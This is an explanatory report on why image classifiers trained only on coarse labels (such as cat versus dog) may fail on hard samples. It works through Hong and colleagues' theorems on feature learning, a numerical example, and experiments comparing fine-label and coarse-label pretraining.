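# Coarse-label training and failure on hard test samples

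## What is coarse-label training, and what makes a test sample hard?

Coarse-label training means training a classifier only on broad categories, such as "cat" and "dog", even though each category contains narrower ones, such as Persian cats and poodles. It is the obvious choice when only the broad answer is needed. However, the classifier may do well on ordinary photographs but badly on unusual ones that a classifier trained on breed names would have got right.

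The cat-and-dog example comes from *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024). Ear shape separates most cats from most dogs, and most photographs of either animal show the ears. A close-up of a cat's fur shows only the texture of the coat, which differs from breed to breed. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs may never have learned what a Persian's coat looks like, because ear shape was nearly always enough to tell them apart.

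### Labels and features at two levels

Most objects have several correct names. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cat is also a mammal, an animal and a pet. Many data sets arrange such names in a label hierarchy, a tree that runs from broad categories down to narrow ones. The photograph collection ImageNet takes its tree from WordNet, a database of English words organised by meaning. Biologists have the Linnaean classification of species, and doctors have the International Classification of Diseases. A broad category in such a tree, like "dog", is called a superclass, and a narrower category inside it, like "poodle", is called a subclass.

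Label granularity is how finely the labels divide the data, usually measured by the number of classes. It can vary greatly while the photographs stay the same. The large version of ImageNet has 21,843 classes at its finest level. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same five authors, replaced each label with the one nine steps further up the label tree, which left 38 classes.

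Real image collections often mix coarse and fine labels. Park, Wang and Yu (2025), in *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition*, note that a distant bird may be labeled "bird" and a sharp close-up "bald eagle". The cat-and-dog example ignores this complication and assumes that every photograph has a correct label at both levels.

A cat-or-dog classifier can be trained on the two superclass labels, which is coarse-label training, or on the breed labels, which is fine-label training. Either way, the score depends only on whether the final answer, cat or dog, is right, so a network trained on breeds needs a rule for turning its breed answer into a superclass answer. Pirovano and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the breeds in each superclass. In their theoretical work, Hong and colleagues instead take the superclass of the single highest-scoring breed. The two rules usually agree,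 but they can differ. If a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.3 for poodle, 0.3 for beagle and 0.4 for Persian cat, adding up gives "dog", by 0.6 to 0.4, while the highest single breed gives "cat". A third approach, common in practical experiments, is to train on the fine labels first and then continue training the same network on the coarse ones.

The argument about which labels to use depends on features, meaning visual patterns that help to identify what is in a picture. A common feature is one that most members of a superclass share and that is enough to identify them, such as the shape of a dog's ears. A subclass feature is typical of only one subclass, such as the texture of a poodle's coat, so it is rarer in the superclass as a whole. If a dataset has equal numbers of photographs of 100 dog breeds, the poodle's coat can appear in at most about 1% of them, while dog-shaped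 ears appear in nearly all. Among the poodle photographs alone, the coat appears about as often as the ears.

An easy sample is an input that contains the common feature of its superclass. In a hard sample, that feature is missing or weak, so only subclass features identify it. Hong and colleagues model an image as a set of small patches. In an easy sample, some patches carry the common feature, a similar number carry the subclass feature, and the rest are noise. To build a hard sample, they replace the common-feature patches with noise and keep the subclass-feature patches. They also add a few patches with a faint trace of the *other* superclass's common feature, which is weak evidence for the wrong superclass, like a fold of cloth behind a cat that resembles a dog's ear. Finally, they add one patch of unusually strong noise.

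Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, had already described classes as having several identifying features, some of which may be absent from a given picture. For example, headlights, wheels or windows are each enough to identify a car, and a typical photograph shows all of them, but one taken from the front may show no wheels. In their account, these features are equally common. Hong and colleagues add the hierarchy, in which one feature belongs to the whole superclass and the others each belong to a small part of it.

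### How a classifier learns from its labels

A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels takes 30,000 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel (Hanada, 2026, in the lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists*). A classifier is a formula that turns this list into a probability for each class. Training is the search for good values of the formula's adjustable numbers, called parameters. The developer splits the labelled photographs into a training set, which is used in the search, and a test set, which is used to measure the result. Without the split, a classifier that had only memorised its training photographs would look perfect.

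The search needs a measure of how wrong the network currently is. The usual one for classification is the cross-entropy loss. For a single photograph with one correct label, it is

loss = −log(probability the network gives to the correct label).

If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. At 0.5 it is about 0.69, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6. The loss for the whole training set is the sum of the losses on its photographs, so a confident mistake adds far more to it than a confident correct answer does.

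Gradient descent is the standard method for making this sum smaller. Hanada compares it to finding the bottom of a valley in the dark with the help of a ball: put the ball down, let it roll a little, stop it, and repeat. The position of the ball stands for the parameters and the height of the ground for the loss. In symbols, each parameter θ changes at every step by

θ → θ − ε · ∂J/∂θ,

where J is the loss, ∂J/∂θ is the slope of the ground in the direction of that parameter, and ε, the learning rate, sets how far the ball rolls each time. In practice each step uses a small random batch of photographs and not the whole set. The ball may also settle in a hollow that is not the lowest point of the landscape.

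How much one photograph contributes to a training step depends on the slope of the loss with respect to the network's score for each class. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that this slope equals the probability the network gives the class, minus 1 if the class is correct. If the network already gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the slope for that label's score has a size of 0.01. At a probability of 0.5, it is fifty times as large. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that once the network classifies an example correctly by a wide margin, that example contributes almost nothing to further learning.

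The labels enter this procedure only as the "correct label" in the loss. If the labels are "cat" and "dog", the network has no output for "poodle", and confusing a poodle with a beagle adds nothing to the loss. With breed labels, the same confusion increases the loss, and gradient descent changes the parameters to reduce it.

It helps to think of the network itself in two parts. The first and much larger part, the backbone, turns the image into a shorter list of numbers, the network's internal representation of that image. The second part is a linear layer, which computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of those numbers. Hong and colleagues write the score of class *c* for an image *X* as

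F_c(X) = ⟨a_c, h(Θ; X)⟩,

where h is the backbone, Θ its parameters, a_c the list of weights for class *c*, and the angle brackets stand for "multiply item by item and add up". A standard function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. Information about fur can fail to reach the answer in two different ways under this scheme. The backbone may never extract it, so that h contains nothing about coats. Or h may contain it while the weights in a_c give it little or no influence. The cat-or-dog error can look exactly the same in both cases.

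### The claim

Hong and colleagues argue in the 2023 paper, and again in the 2024 journal paper, that coarse-label training produces a network with low error on easy samples and high error on hard ones. They argue that fine-label training on the same photographs keeps error low on easy samples and also lowers it on hard ones. Both papers contain a theorem to this effect for a small network and idealised data.

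Such a failure could easily go unnoticed in the ordinary test score. If 2% of the test photographs are hard and the network gets half of those wrong but everything else right, its accuracy is still 99%.

The claim is about the choice of labels for a fixed set of photographs, not the benefits of more data. It assumes that the fine labels are free of errors and pick out features relevant to the coarse task. In the theoretical version, the training set contains only easy samples, so hard ones, such as a close-up of fur, first appear at test time. Hong and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the great majority of samples are easy in practice, but they concede that the theory presents the network's bias "in an exaggerated fashion".

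Finer labels may also not help at all. Pirovano and colleagues consider a network that has to separate animals from vehicles. Paws and wheels may be enough to tell the two apart. If so, splitting vehicles into cars and trucks makes the network use some of its capacity to learn distinctions that don't help with the task. Whether fine labels help or hurt would then depend on how often the common feature fails to identify the class, and on whether the finer distinctions help in those cases.

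### Three meanings of "hard"

Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, find no consensus on what "hard" means, and Pukowski and Lu (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance*, show that its meaning varies between branches of machine learning. A hard example can be one close to the boundary between two classes, one that leaves the model uncertain, or one that the model wrongly assigns to the class it is meant to detect. Three meanings are especially easy to confuse when discussing coarse labels.

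In the claim above and the rest of this report, a hard sample is one whose common feature is missing or weak. Whether a sample is hard depends on the picture and the task, not on any trained network. The fur close-up is hard when the task is to tell cats from dogs, but easy when the task is to tell animals from vehicles, because any kind of fur indicates an animal.

People also call a sample hard because it belongs to a subclass on which the classifier scores badly, as in "Persian cats are hard for this model". This kind of difficulty is a property of a group, measured on a particular network. *GeoHard* (2024) similarly defines the hardness of a class by averaging performance on it over several models and training methods. A low score may be unrelated to a missing common feature. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner,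 Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) lists rarity and poor labels among the possible causes. Photographs also vary within a breed, so a low-scoring breed can include plenty with the ears in full view, and a high-scoring breed can include a few close-ups of fur.

Finally, "hard" can describe how a network's predictions for an example change during training. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, count how often a network classifies a training example correctly and later gets it wrong again. A related measure is the training step after which the prediction for an example no longer changes. These measures are convenient because they require no knowledge of what is in the picture, but Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, object that a single score cannot distinguish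 examples that are difficult for different reasons. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) separates mislabelled, rare and complex examples for this reason. A fur close-up that appears only in the test set has no forgetting count, because the network never trained on it.

A mislabelled training image can be hard in one of these senses and easy in the others. Suppose a clear photograph of a Siamese cat is labelled "dog". The cat's ears, the common feature, are visible, so the image is an easy sample in the sense used here. It need not belong to a low-scoring subclass either, since the network may well score highly on Siamese cats. Yet the network will probably learn the image's label late and forget it repeatedly, because every correctly labelled cat trains it to answer "cat". When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection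 of small photographs in ten classes, the examples that the network forgot most often were the ones with wrong labels. A researcher who used forgetting counts to look for fur close-ups could easily find mislabelled images instead.

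## Why does a network trained on coarse labels neglect subclass features?

Hong and colleagues attribute the neglect of subclass features to how often each feature appears in the training data. A Persian's coat appears in far fewer cat photographs than cat-shaped ears do, so the network learns the coat more slowly. Once the network can label the photographs correctly from the ears, it learns every feature very slowly, including the coat. The proof in their 2024 paper depends heavily on its data model, which they adapted from earlier work on a different problem.

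### The multi-view idea

Allen-Zhu and Li wanted to explain why averaging the outputs of several networks works so well. Ten networks with the same design and training photographs, differing only in the random numbers they start from, have nearly identical accuracies, yet the average of their outputs is clearly more accurate than any one of them. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the standard ResNet-34 design scored about 72% alone and 77% as an average of ten.

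One explanation is that each network learns only some of a class's identifying features. In a simple example, each of two classes has two features, either of which is enough to identify it. In each class, 80% of examples show both features, 10% show only the first and 10% show only the second. A network trained by gradient descent soon learns one feature per class, which is enough to classify 90% of the training examples. Those examples then have almost no further influence on training. The network memorises accidental details of the remaining 10% and never learns the missing feature. It finishes with 100% accuracy on the training set and 90% on new examples. The feature learned varies randomly between networks, so ten networks together will usually cover both.

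Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for a two-layer network, and they also looked for the same redundancy in real networks. They trained new networks on only some of the channels in an intermediate layer's output. With an eighth of the channels, one design's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 76.1% to 70.8%, while the accuracy of the averaged networks fell only from 80.3% to 78.8%. This is good evidence that photographs offer several ways to identify the right class, but weaker evidence about the order in which networks learn them. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) treats the multi-view account as a hypothesis.

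In that account, which feature a network learns depends on its random initialization. In the hierarchical version from Hong and colleagues, it depends on how often the feature appears, so averaging networks helps less. If ten coarse-label networks have all learned ears and neglected coats, their average will neglect coats too.

### The data model

The model has two superclasses, + and −, with k subclasses each. For example, the superclasses could be cats and dogs, and the subclasses their breeds. An image X is a collection of P patches, each a vector of d numbers. A patch can represent raw pixels or the output of an earlier layer in a larger network.

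Every feature is a fixed vector of length 1. Write v₊ for the common feature of cats, v₋ for that of dogs, and v₊,c for the coat of cat breed c. All these vectors are at right angles to one another, so a detector that points exactly along one of them gives no response to the rest. A picture of a cat of breed c has three kinds of patch:

- common-feature patches, α·v₊ + noise, with α close to 1
- subclass-feature patches, α·v₊,c + noise, again with α close to 1
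- noise patches, which contain only weak random noise.

An easy sample has about s* common-feature patches and about s* subclass-feature patches in random positions, and the rest of its patches are noise. A hard sample has distracting patches, which contain faint traces of the wrong superclass. Each distracting patch has the form α†·v₋ + noise, where α† is between 1/log⁴(d) and roughly 1/log(d).

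Each training batch has the same number of examples of every breed, all of them easy. Hong and colleagues (2023) specify a fresh batch for every training step, so the network never trains on the same picture twice. A shortage of photographs therefore cannot explain why it neglects subclass features.

### The network

Each superclass has its own set of m neurons. A neuron consists of a weight vector w and a single number b, the bias. Its response to a patch x is σ(⟨w, x⟩ + b), where σ(z) = max(0, z) is the "rectified linear unit", or ReLU: it passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The score for class c adds up the responses of that class's neurons to all the patches:

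F_c(X) = Σ_r Σ_p σ(⟨w_{c,r}, x_p⟩ + b_{c,r}),

where r runs over the neurons and p over the patches. Because every neuron looks at every patch, the position of a feature makes no difference. This is what makes the network "convolutional".

Normally, each neuron's response also has an adjustable weight in the second layer. Hong and colleagues fix all these weights at 1 to focus on how the network learns its features. A cat neuron can then only raise the cat score. The network therefore cannot detect fur and then give it no weight, which is one of the two ways information about fur can fail to reach the answer.

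The bias acts as a threshold. It starts slightly below zero and decreases a little with every step, so a neuron does not respond to a patch that matches its weights only weakly. Without a threshold, faint noise from many patches would add up and obscure the features. Hong and colleagues point out that a linear model, which has no ReLU, could not reach a low error on these data even if its weights matched the true features perfectly.

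### How ears get ahead of fur

Before training, the network responds to a Persian's coat about as strongly as to a cat's ears. The weights begin as tiny random numbers, so by chance some neurons point towards the ears and some towards each of the coats. To clear the threshold, a neuron's match with a feature has to be very good, about six standard deviations better than average for d = 10,000. But the network is extremely wide, with more than d² neurons per superclass as an order of magnitude, so every feature has a group of neurons that clear the threshold. Hong and colleagues prove that these groups are almost equal in size and respond with similar strength.

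**Ear detectors grow k times faster.** Gradient descent strengthens a detector in proportion to the number of patches that activate it. Half of a batch of N pictures are cats, which gives about N·s*/2 ear patches. Only N/(2k) of the pictures are Persians, which gives about N·s*/(2k) patches of Persian coat. At this stage the network gives every picture a probability of about 1/2 for each superclass, so all pictures have the same influence. The change per step is roughly

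ear detector: ε · ½ · s*/(2P), in the direction of v₊

coat detector: ε · ½ · s*/(2kP), in the direction of v₊,c

where ε is the learning rate. With 30 breeds, the ear detectors grow 30 times as fast.

**Then the gradients fade.** A picture's influence on training, 1 minus the probability of its correct label, shrinks as the ear response grows. For a cat picture with score F for "cat" and next to nothing for "dog", the influence is about e^(−F), so the score grows by

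F(t+1) − F(t) ≈ C · e^(−F(t)),

with C a constant. The solution is approximately F(t) = log(C·t + constant), which means that the response grows only as the logarithm of the training time. Hong and colleagues allow any training time that is polynomial in d, their stand-in for what is practically feasible. Within that time the response to the ears reaches the order of log(d).

The fading also slows the coat detectors, because they learn from the same cat pictures. Hong and colleagues prove that the ratio of about 1 to k holds for every update and for the running total, so the coat detectors never catch up. The response to the coat is therefore at most of the order of log(d)/k, which shrinks towards zero as d increases under their assumption that k grows faster than log(d). Other researchers have studied related effects under the names gradient starvation and simplicity bias.

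### Theorem 5.1

Two pieces of notation are needed to state the result. A quantity is o(1) if it tends to zero as d grows, and Ω(1) if it stays above some fixed positive number. Suppose that k is at least a sufficiently high power of log(d), and that training uses coarse labels and a suitable step size. With high probability, there is then a time T*, polynomial in d, from which point on

- the training loss is o(1), and
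- the probability of an error on an easy test sample is o(1).

But throughout training, up to any time polynomial in d, the network misclassifies a hard test sample with probability Ω(1).

The theorem establishes only that this last probability, the error on hard samples, does not vanish. It does not give a specific value, such as 50%.

### A worked example

For example, if d = 10,000, k = 30, all the hidden constants are one, and each picture has just one patch of each relevant kind, then the response to the ears is log(10,000) ≈ 9.21 and the response to the coat is 9.21/30 ≈ 0.31. A distracting patch a tenth as strong as real dog ears produces a response of about 0.92 from the dog neurons.

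| Picture | Cat score | Dog score | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat, ears and coat visible | 9.52 | 0 | 99.99% |
| Fur close-up, one distracting patch | 0.31 | 0.92 | 35% |
| Fur close-up, no distracting patch | 0.31 | 0 | 58% |

A trace of dog ear at a tenth of full strength is enough to make the network classify a close-up of a cat as a dog. The cat and dog scores for this image are both proportional to log(d), so that factor cancels when they are compared, and the network misclassifies the image whenever the strength of the dog-ear patch exceeds 1/k. This threshold is about 3% with 30 breeds and 1% with 100.

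The number of patches also matters. If ten patches showed the coat and only one was distracting, the coat would outweigh the distraction, 10/30 to 1/10. The proof excludes such cases by requiring k to be at least s*·log⁵(d).

That requirement also puts the example far outside the range the theorem covers. When d = 10,000, the proof requires k to be at most d^0.4, or about 40, but even with s* = 1 the lower limit is log⁵(d), or about 66,000. No value of k satisfies both limits until d reaches about 10²¹, and the proof's conditions on s* push that figure much higher. Hong and colleagues say they chose these ranges to keep the proofs simple and believe wider ones would work. They may well be right, since nothing in the mechanism seems to depend on such huge numbers. Still, the theorem cannot be used to predict how large the effect will be in a network of ordinary size.

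### Why longer training does not help

In the worked example, longer training strengthens the slowly growing coat response but makes the network more confident in the wrong answer. Growth is logarithmic, so doubling the coat response from 0.31 to 0.61 would take about 10,000 times as many training steps. Over the same period, the response to dog ears in the distracting patch would also double, from 0.92 to 1.84. The network would then assign a 77% probability to the close-up showing a dog, up from 65%.

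More photographs of the same kind would not help either. The network in the theorem already receives an unlimited supply of them, and every batch has the same 30 to 1 imbalance.

### What fine labels change

Theorem 5.2 covers the same data with breed labels. The network now has 2k outputs, each with its own neurons, and it predicts the superclass of the highest-scoring breed. If k is at most d^0.4, the probability of a cat-or-dog error falls to o(1) on both easy and hard samples within polynomial time. The limit on k excludes extreme cases, such as every photograph having its own label, where the network would have to rely on trivial differences between pictures.

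The proof follows the same steps, except that coat patches are now as frequent as ear patches among the photographs labelled "Persian". The coat and ear detectors in the Persian output's group of neurons therefore grow at similar speeds, and both reach a response that does not shrink as d grows. A distracting patch at a tenth of full strength then produces only about a tenth of the coat's response, so the network correctly classifies the close-up as a cat.

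With 30 breeds of each animal, the network has 60 outputs, each starting with a probability of 1/60. Under the update rule, a Persian photograph strengthens both the ear and the coat detectors in the Persian group with an influence of 59/60. Photographs of the other 29 cat breeds also show ears but are not labeled "Persian", so each breed weakens the Persian group's ear detectors with an influence of 1/60. The net influence is 59/60 − 29/60 = 1/2 for the ears and 59/60 for the coat. The coat detectors therefore start out growing about twice as fast as the ear detectors, whereas under coarse labels they grew 30 times more slowly than the ear detectors.

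In absolute terms, the coat detectors' growth has changed much less. Under coarse labels, a Persian photograph strengthens these detectors with an initial influence of 1/2, so breed labels only double their speed at first. Breed labels help more later. Ears cannot distinguish a Persian from a Siamese, so a network that has learned only ears still has a high loss on the breed task, and the gradients stay large until the coat detectors have grown.

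### Does the failure need the distracting patches?

In the table above, the close-up without a distracting patch is classified correctly, with a score of 0.31 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". This holds beyond the numbers in the table, because Hong and colleagues prove that the neurons do not respond to ordinary noise patches and that the dog neurons' response to cat features never grows beyond its tiny starting value. Without distracting patches, almost nothing supports "dog", so even a small response to the coat is enough for the classifier to choose "cat".

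The remaining factor is the one patch of strong noise in every hard sample. It acts through the random starting weights, and the proof shows that its effect never rises above the starting level. Early in training, when the network has learned almost nothing, this effect is enough to make the answer close to chance. Late in training, it looks negligible even compared with the weak coat response, because the starting weights are so small. So in this model, the failure of a fully trained network appears to depend on the distracting patches. The paper's summary that such a network "simply cannot classify the hard ones" is too strong.

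The weaker version is still troubling because the distraction only has to exceed 1/k of full strength, and real photographs are full of cushions, shadows and other animals. Real networks are also unlikely to ignore everything irrelevant completely. The correct answer leads by 9.5 on an ordinary cat but by only 0.3 on a close-up, so a disturbance too small to matter in the first picture can change the answer in the second. Hong and colleagues describe this more accurately in the 2023 paper, where they write that distracting patterns can easily mislead the network when the common features are weak.

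### What if some training photographs are hard?

The theorem assumes that every training photograph shows the common feature, and its result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose one in a thousand Persian training photographs were a fur close-up with a distracting patch. By the end of the worked example, each ordinary Persian photograph has an influence on training of about 0.00007, while each close-up has an influence of 0.65. Together, the close-ups would then act on the coat detectors about nine times as strongly as all the other Persian photographs combined, until the network got them right. With a fresh batch at every step, the network should eventually learn the coat from coarse labels alone.

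Hong and colleagues reply that real training sets are finite and flawed. They argue that even if a few hard samples are present, the network may overfit severely before it learns the subclass features, because it learns rare features more slowly and noise corrupts them more. They leave a proof to future work.

The multi-view result gives this reply some support. In Allen-Zhu and Li's simple example, a fifth of the training examples lack one of the features, and the network memorises those it cannot classify from the features it has already learned, without learning anything new from them. But it can memorise them only because it trains on the same examples repeatedly. For a real coarse-label network, then, much depends on whether it learns the coat from its few close-ups before it memorises them individually. A theorem that assumes unlimited fresh data does not settle which happens first.

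### Separate neurons and unrelated features

Hong and colleagues answer the general complaint that their setting is restrictive by saying that other theoretical papers use similar settings and that the available mathematical tools allow little else. This is a fair defence of the proof, but it leaves open which simplifications would change the result if removed.

Papers in this literature often give each class its own neurons to avoid having to track how the classes affect one another's neurons. In an ordinary network the classes share neurons, so one neuron could detect long fur in several cat breeds. Its feature would then appear in more training samples than a feature specific to one breed, which should narrow the gap. The fixed second layer may instead make the gap look too small. If both layers could learn, growth in one would speed up growth in the other, and a feature with an early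 lead might extend it. The net effect of these two simplifications is hard to guess.

The assumption that features are at right angles to each other is more doubtful. The 2023 paper describes it as an intuition pushed "to an extreme", and Allen-Zhu and Li say their own proof also works for features that are only nearly at right angles. But Persian and Siamese coats presumably resemble each other more than either resembles a poodle's. Whatever all cat coats share appears in nearly every cat photograph, so the network would learn it at closer to the speed at which it learns ears. A close-up of fur would then be only partly hard to classify. The theory applies best where subclasses share their common feature and little else.

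The data model also gives the ears and the coat the same number of patches, although the coat covers far more of a photograph of a whole cat. Since growth depends on the number of patches, ten coat patches for every ear patch would reduce the coat's thirtyfold disadvantage to a threefold one. Summed over the ten patches, the response to the coat would be about three times the response to the ears, and even a network trained only on the labels "cat" and "dog" would have learned to use fur.

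## Do finer training labels fix the failure in practice?

In most experiments, finer training labels lower a network's average error on the coarse task. They eliminate between none and about half of the errors, and in some settings they hurt performance. No published experiment appears to have measured the error on hard samples separately, so there is only indirect evidence that finer labels fix the failure Hong and colleagues predict.

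### Cats and dogs

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, ran the cat-and-dog experiment several years before the theory appeared. Using about 13,000 ImageNet photographs of five dog breeds and five kinds of cat, including Persians and Siamese, they trained one 18-layer network on the labels "cat" and "dog" and an otherwise identical one on the ten narrower labels. Coarse labels gave 92.68% accuracy on the test photographs, and fine labels gave almost 95% (the paper gives both 94.67% and 94.87%). On a similar task with 17 kinds of fruit and vegetable, fine labels raised accuracy from 89.65% to 93.15%. In both tasks, fine labels on 40% of the photographs worked better than coarse labels on all of them.

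Chen and colleagues' explanation is essentially the one about ears and fur, with whiskers as the common feature. They also tested two other explanations, and the results suggest that the labels themselves do matter. One was that a network with ten outputs does better because it is slightly more flexible than one with two, but giving the coarse-label network an extra layer lowered its accuracy slightly, to 92.2%. They also tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it cannot depend on only a few features, and this raised the accuracy to just 92.8%.

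However, fine labels also raised accuracy on the *training* photographs, from 94.1% to 95.3%. In the theorem, the coarse-label network fits its training set almost perfectly and fails only on hard test samples. In this experiment, the coarse-label network had not fitted its training set, so some of the gain may come from easier training rather than from anything to do with hard samples. Hong and colleagues accept this possibility. Finer labels could, for example, remove some of the flat regions where gradient descent slows down.

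### Eleven groups of living things

Hong and colleagues ran their most thorough experiment on iNaturalist 2021, a collection of photographs of living things whose labels follow biological classification. The task was to sort the photographs into 11 superclasses. They trained ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer network, on 500,000 photographs.

Each network was pretrained for 90 passes through the data on labels from one level of the hierarchy, then fine-tuned for another 90 passes on the 11 superclass labels. The baseline network used the 11 superclass labels in both stages. Training on these labels for two stages instead of one cut the error from 5.87% to 5.25%, so a single-stage baseline would have made the benefit of fine labels look more than twice as large.

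| Pretraining classes | Error, ResNet-34 | Error, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (baseline) | 5.25% | 4.43% |
| 13 | 5.40% | 4.44% |
| 51 | 5.10% | 4.36% |
| 273 | 4.83% | 4.22% |
| 1,103 | 4.79% | 4.20% |
| 4,884 | 4.82% | 4.23% |
| 6,485 | 4.84% | 4.33% |

The ResNet-34 figures are averages over at least six runs, with standard deviations below 0.08 points, so the fall from 5.25% to 4.79% is too large to be chance. The small rise afterwards could easily be noise in ResNet-34, although the rise is clearer in ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same family. At the extreme, when Hong and colleagues gave every photograph its own label, the ResNet-34 error was 6.54%.

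### Do the labels have to mean anything?

Adding more classes is not enough to reduce error. When Hong and colleagues assigned photographs to pretraining classes at random, the ResNet-34 error was between 6.10% and 6.61%, whatever the number of classes. That is worse than the 5.87% error without pretraining.

Hong and colleagues also generated subclasses automatically. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and a standard clustering method called k-means grouped photographs with similar lists. Clustering within each superclass gave an error of 5.14% with 22 clusters, slightly better than the baseline, but the error rose steadily to 5.37% as the number of clusters increased to 22,528. Making the clusters more equal in size did not help. Clustering the whole dataset at once, so that one cluster could contain members of several superclasses,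 gave errors between 5.42% and 5.60%, worse than the baseline. They conclude that fine labels have to pick out consistent features that are relevant to the coarse task.

Even good fine labels quickly lose their value when some of them are wrong. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained networks to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, where fine labels raised accuracy by 0.78 points. They then replaced some of the fine labels with random ones from the same superclass, so a cat might be labeled "frog" but never "truck". With a 3% chance of replacement, the gain shrank to 0.13 points, and with a 10% chance, it became a loss of 0.30 points.

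### ImageNet

Hong and colleagues also tested a much coarser question, whether a photograph shows a living thing, on the large version of ImageNet. They trained ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on about 12.7 million images. Pretraining on the two target labels gave an error of 7.90%. The error fell to 7.55% with 38 pretraining classes, 6.97% with 519 and 6.56% with all 21,843. The total improvement is roughly 1,370 more correct answers on the validation set of 102,400 images.

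They could do only one run per level, so small differences between levels mean little. The gain also depended on fine-tuning. When they froze the network pretrained on 21,843 classes and trained only a new linear layer for the living-thing question, its accuracy was 87.5%, compared with 91.7% for the network pretrained on the two target labels. In Theorem 5.2, a fine-label network does well on the coarse task without a second stage of training.

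Their best-known figures come from a different experiment, in which they pretrained on the large ImageNet and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, the common 1,000-class version.

| Pretraining classes | Accuracy on ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|
| 38 | 72.75% |
| 160 | 75.53% |
| 519 | 77.53% |
| 2,281 | 80.26% |
| 5,995 | 81.28% |
| 21,843 | 82.51% |

Most of the rise of almost ten points comes from including the three coarsest levels, which have fewer classes than the 1,000-class target. These levels measure how well a network pretrained on broad labels can later learn narrower ones, which is the reverse of fine-label training for a coarse task. Among the levels with more than 1,000 classes, the gain is 2.25 points. Even this may overstate the benefit of fine labels, because the 2,281-class level is two steps up the label tree, where some of the many dog breeds that ImageNet-1k separates have probably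 merged.

Finer labels did not help in one experiment on ImageNet-1k. The dataset has no finer labels of its own, so Hong and colleagues split each class into two, four or eight clusters and pretrained a ResNet-50 with the clusters as labels. The error was between 23.4% and 23.8%, against 23.3% for the baseline. Splitting each class at random worked just as well as clustering. They attribute the result to a lack of data, since each class has only about 1,000 photographs and a split into eight leaves around 125 per cluster.

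### What the averages hide

All these figures are averages over a whole test set, so they don't show whether the gains came from hard samples. On iNaturalist, a gain of 0.46 points means 46 more correct answers in every 10,000 photographs. If 1% of the photographs were hard and the coarse-label network got nearly all of those wrong, fine labels could produce the entire gain by fixing about half of them. But the 46 photographs could equally be ordinary ones near the border between two superclasses. The gain is also a net figure, so fine labels might have corrected 146 answers and made 100 others wrong.

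In their 2023 paper, Hong and colleagues suggest that fine-grained features "potentially help" with a small set of samples that are too hard for a network pretrained on coarser labels. They infer this from their ImageNet-1k results, where coarse pretraining was already enough to classify most images correctly and finer labels added a small gain. The theory predicts a small gain if hard samples are rare, but almost any modest improvement in training would also produce one.

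After fine-label pretraining, the error on iNaturalist was still 91% of the baseline error. Under Theorem 5.2, the error on hard samples falls almost to zero. Either most of the baseline's errors were not on the theory's hard samples, or fine labels fix far fewer of the errors on hard samples in practice than in the theory.

### When finer labels do harm

Pirovano and colleagues found that fine labels can also make a network worse at the coarse task. They took eight classes from each of four small-image datasets (handwritten digits, cursive Japanese characters, clothing and CIFAR-10) and grouped them into two superclasses of four. They trained small networks with one hidden layer, usually of ten neurons, and repeated each comparison 30 times.

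On all four collections, fine labels worked better than coarse ones when there were few training images, but worse when there were many. The same reversal appeared when the task was to predict forest type from map data instead of images. For a fixed number of images, adding neurons favoured fine labels. The number of parameters per training image therefore seemed to matter, though the point at which the advantage switched differed between datasets.

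Their explanation starts from the loss. Suppose a photograph shows a dog of breed *i*. Let p_i be the probability that the network gives to that breed, and P_dog the total probability that it gives to all dog breeds. The fine-label loss for the photograph splits into two parts:

−log p_i = −log P_dog + log(P_dog / p_i).

The term −log P_dog is the ordinary coarse loss, which penalises the network for confusing dogs with cats. The other term, log(P_dog / p_i), is the intra-class loss, which penalises it for confusing dog breeds with each other. For example, if a network gives a photograph of a poodle probabilities of 0.3 for poodle, 0.6 for beagle and 0.1 for all cats, the coarse loss is about 0.11 and the intra-class loss about 1.10. About 90% of the total loss therefore comes from confusing breeds, which doesn't affect the coarse score.

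When a network has many parameters and few training images, many solutions fit the training set. The intra-class loss favours those that also separate the breeds, and these tend to generalise better. When the network has few parameters and many images, it cannot satisfy both parts of the loss, so it loses some coarse accuracy in separating the breeds. The training results are consistent with this explanation, since the fine-label network's coarse accuracy on its own training images fell as the datasets grew and fine labels lost their advantage.

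This split suggests a compromise, which Pirovano and colleagues propose but have not tested. A developer could minimise

loss = coarse loss + β · intra-class loss,

with β between 0 and 1. Setting β to 1 gives fine-label training, and setting it to 0 removes any reward for telling breeds apart. A suitable value in between would depend on the dataset.

### Boundary redundancy

How much the intra-class loss hurts depends on how the classes are grouped. Separating animals from vehicles doesn't require the boundary between cats and dogs. But if one superclass contains cats and trucks and the other contains dogs and cars, the coarse task does require that boundary. Pirovano and colleagues call the share of unneeded boundaries "boundary redundancy", which is high in the natural grouping and low in the mixed one.

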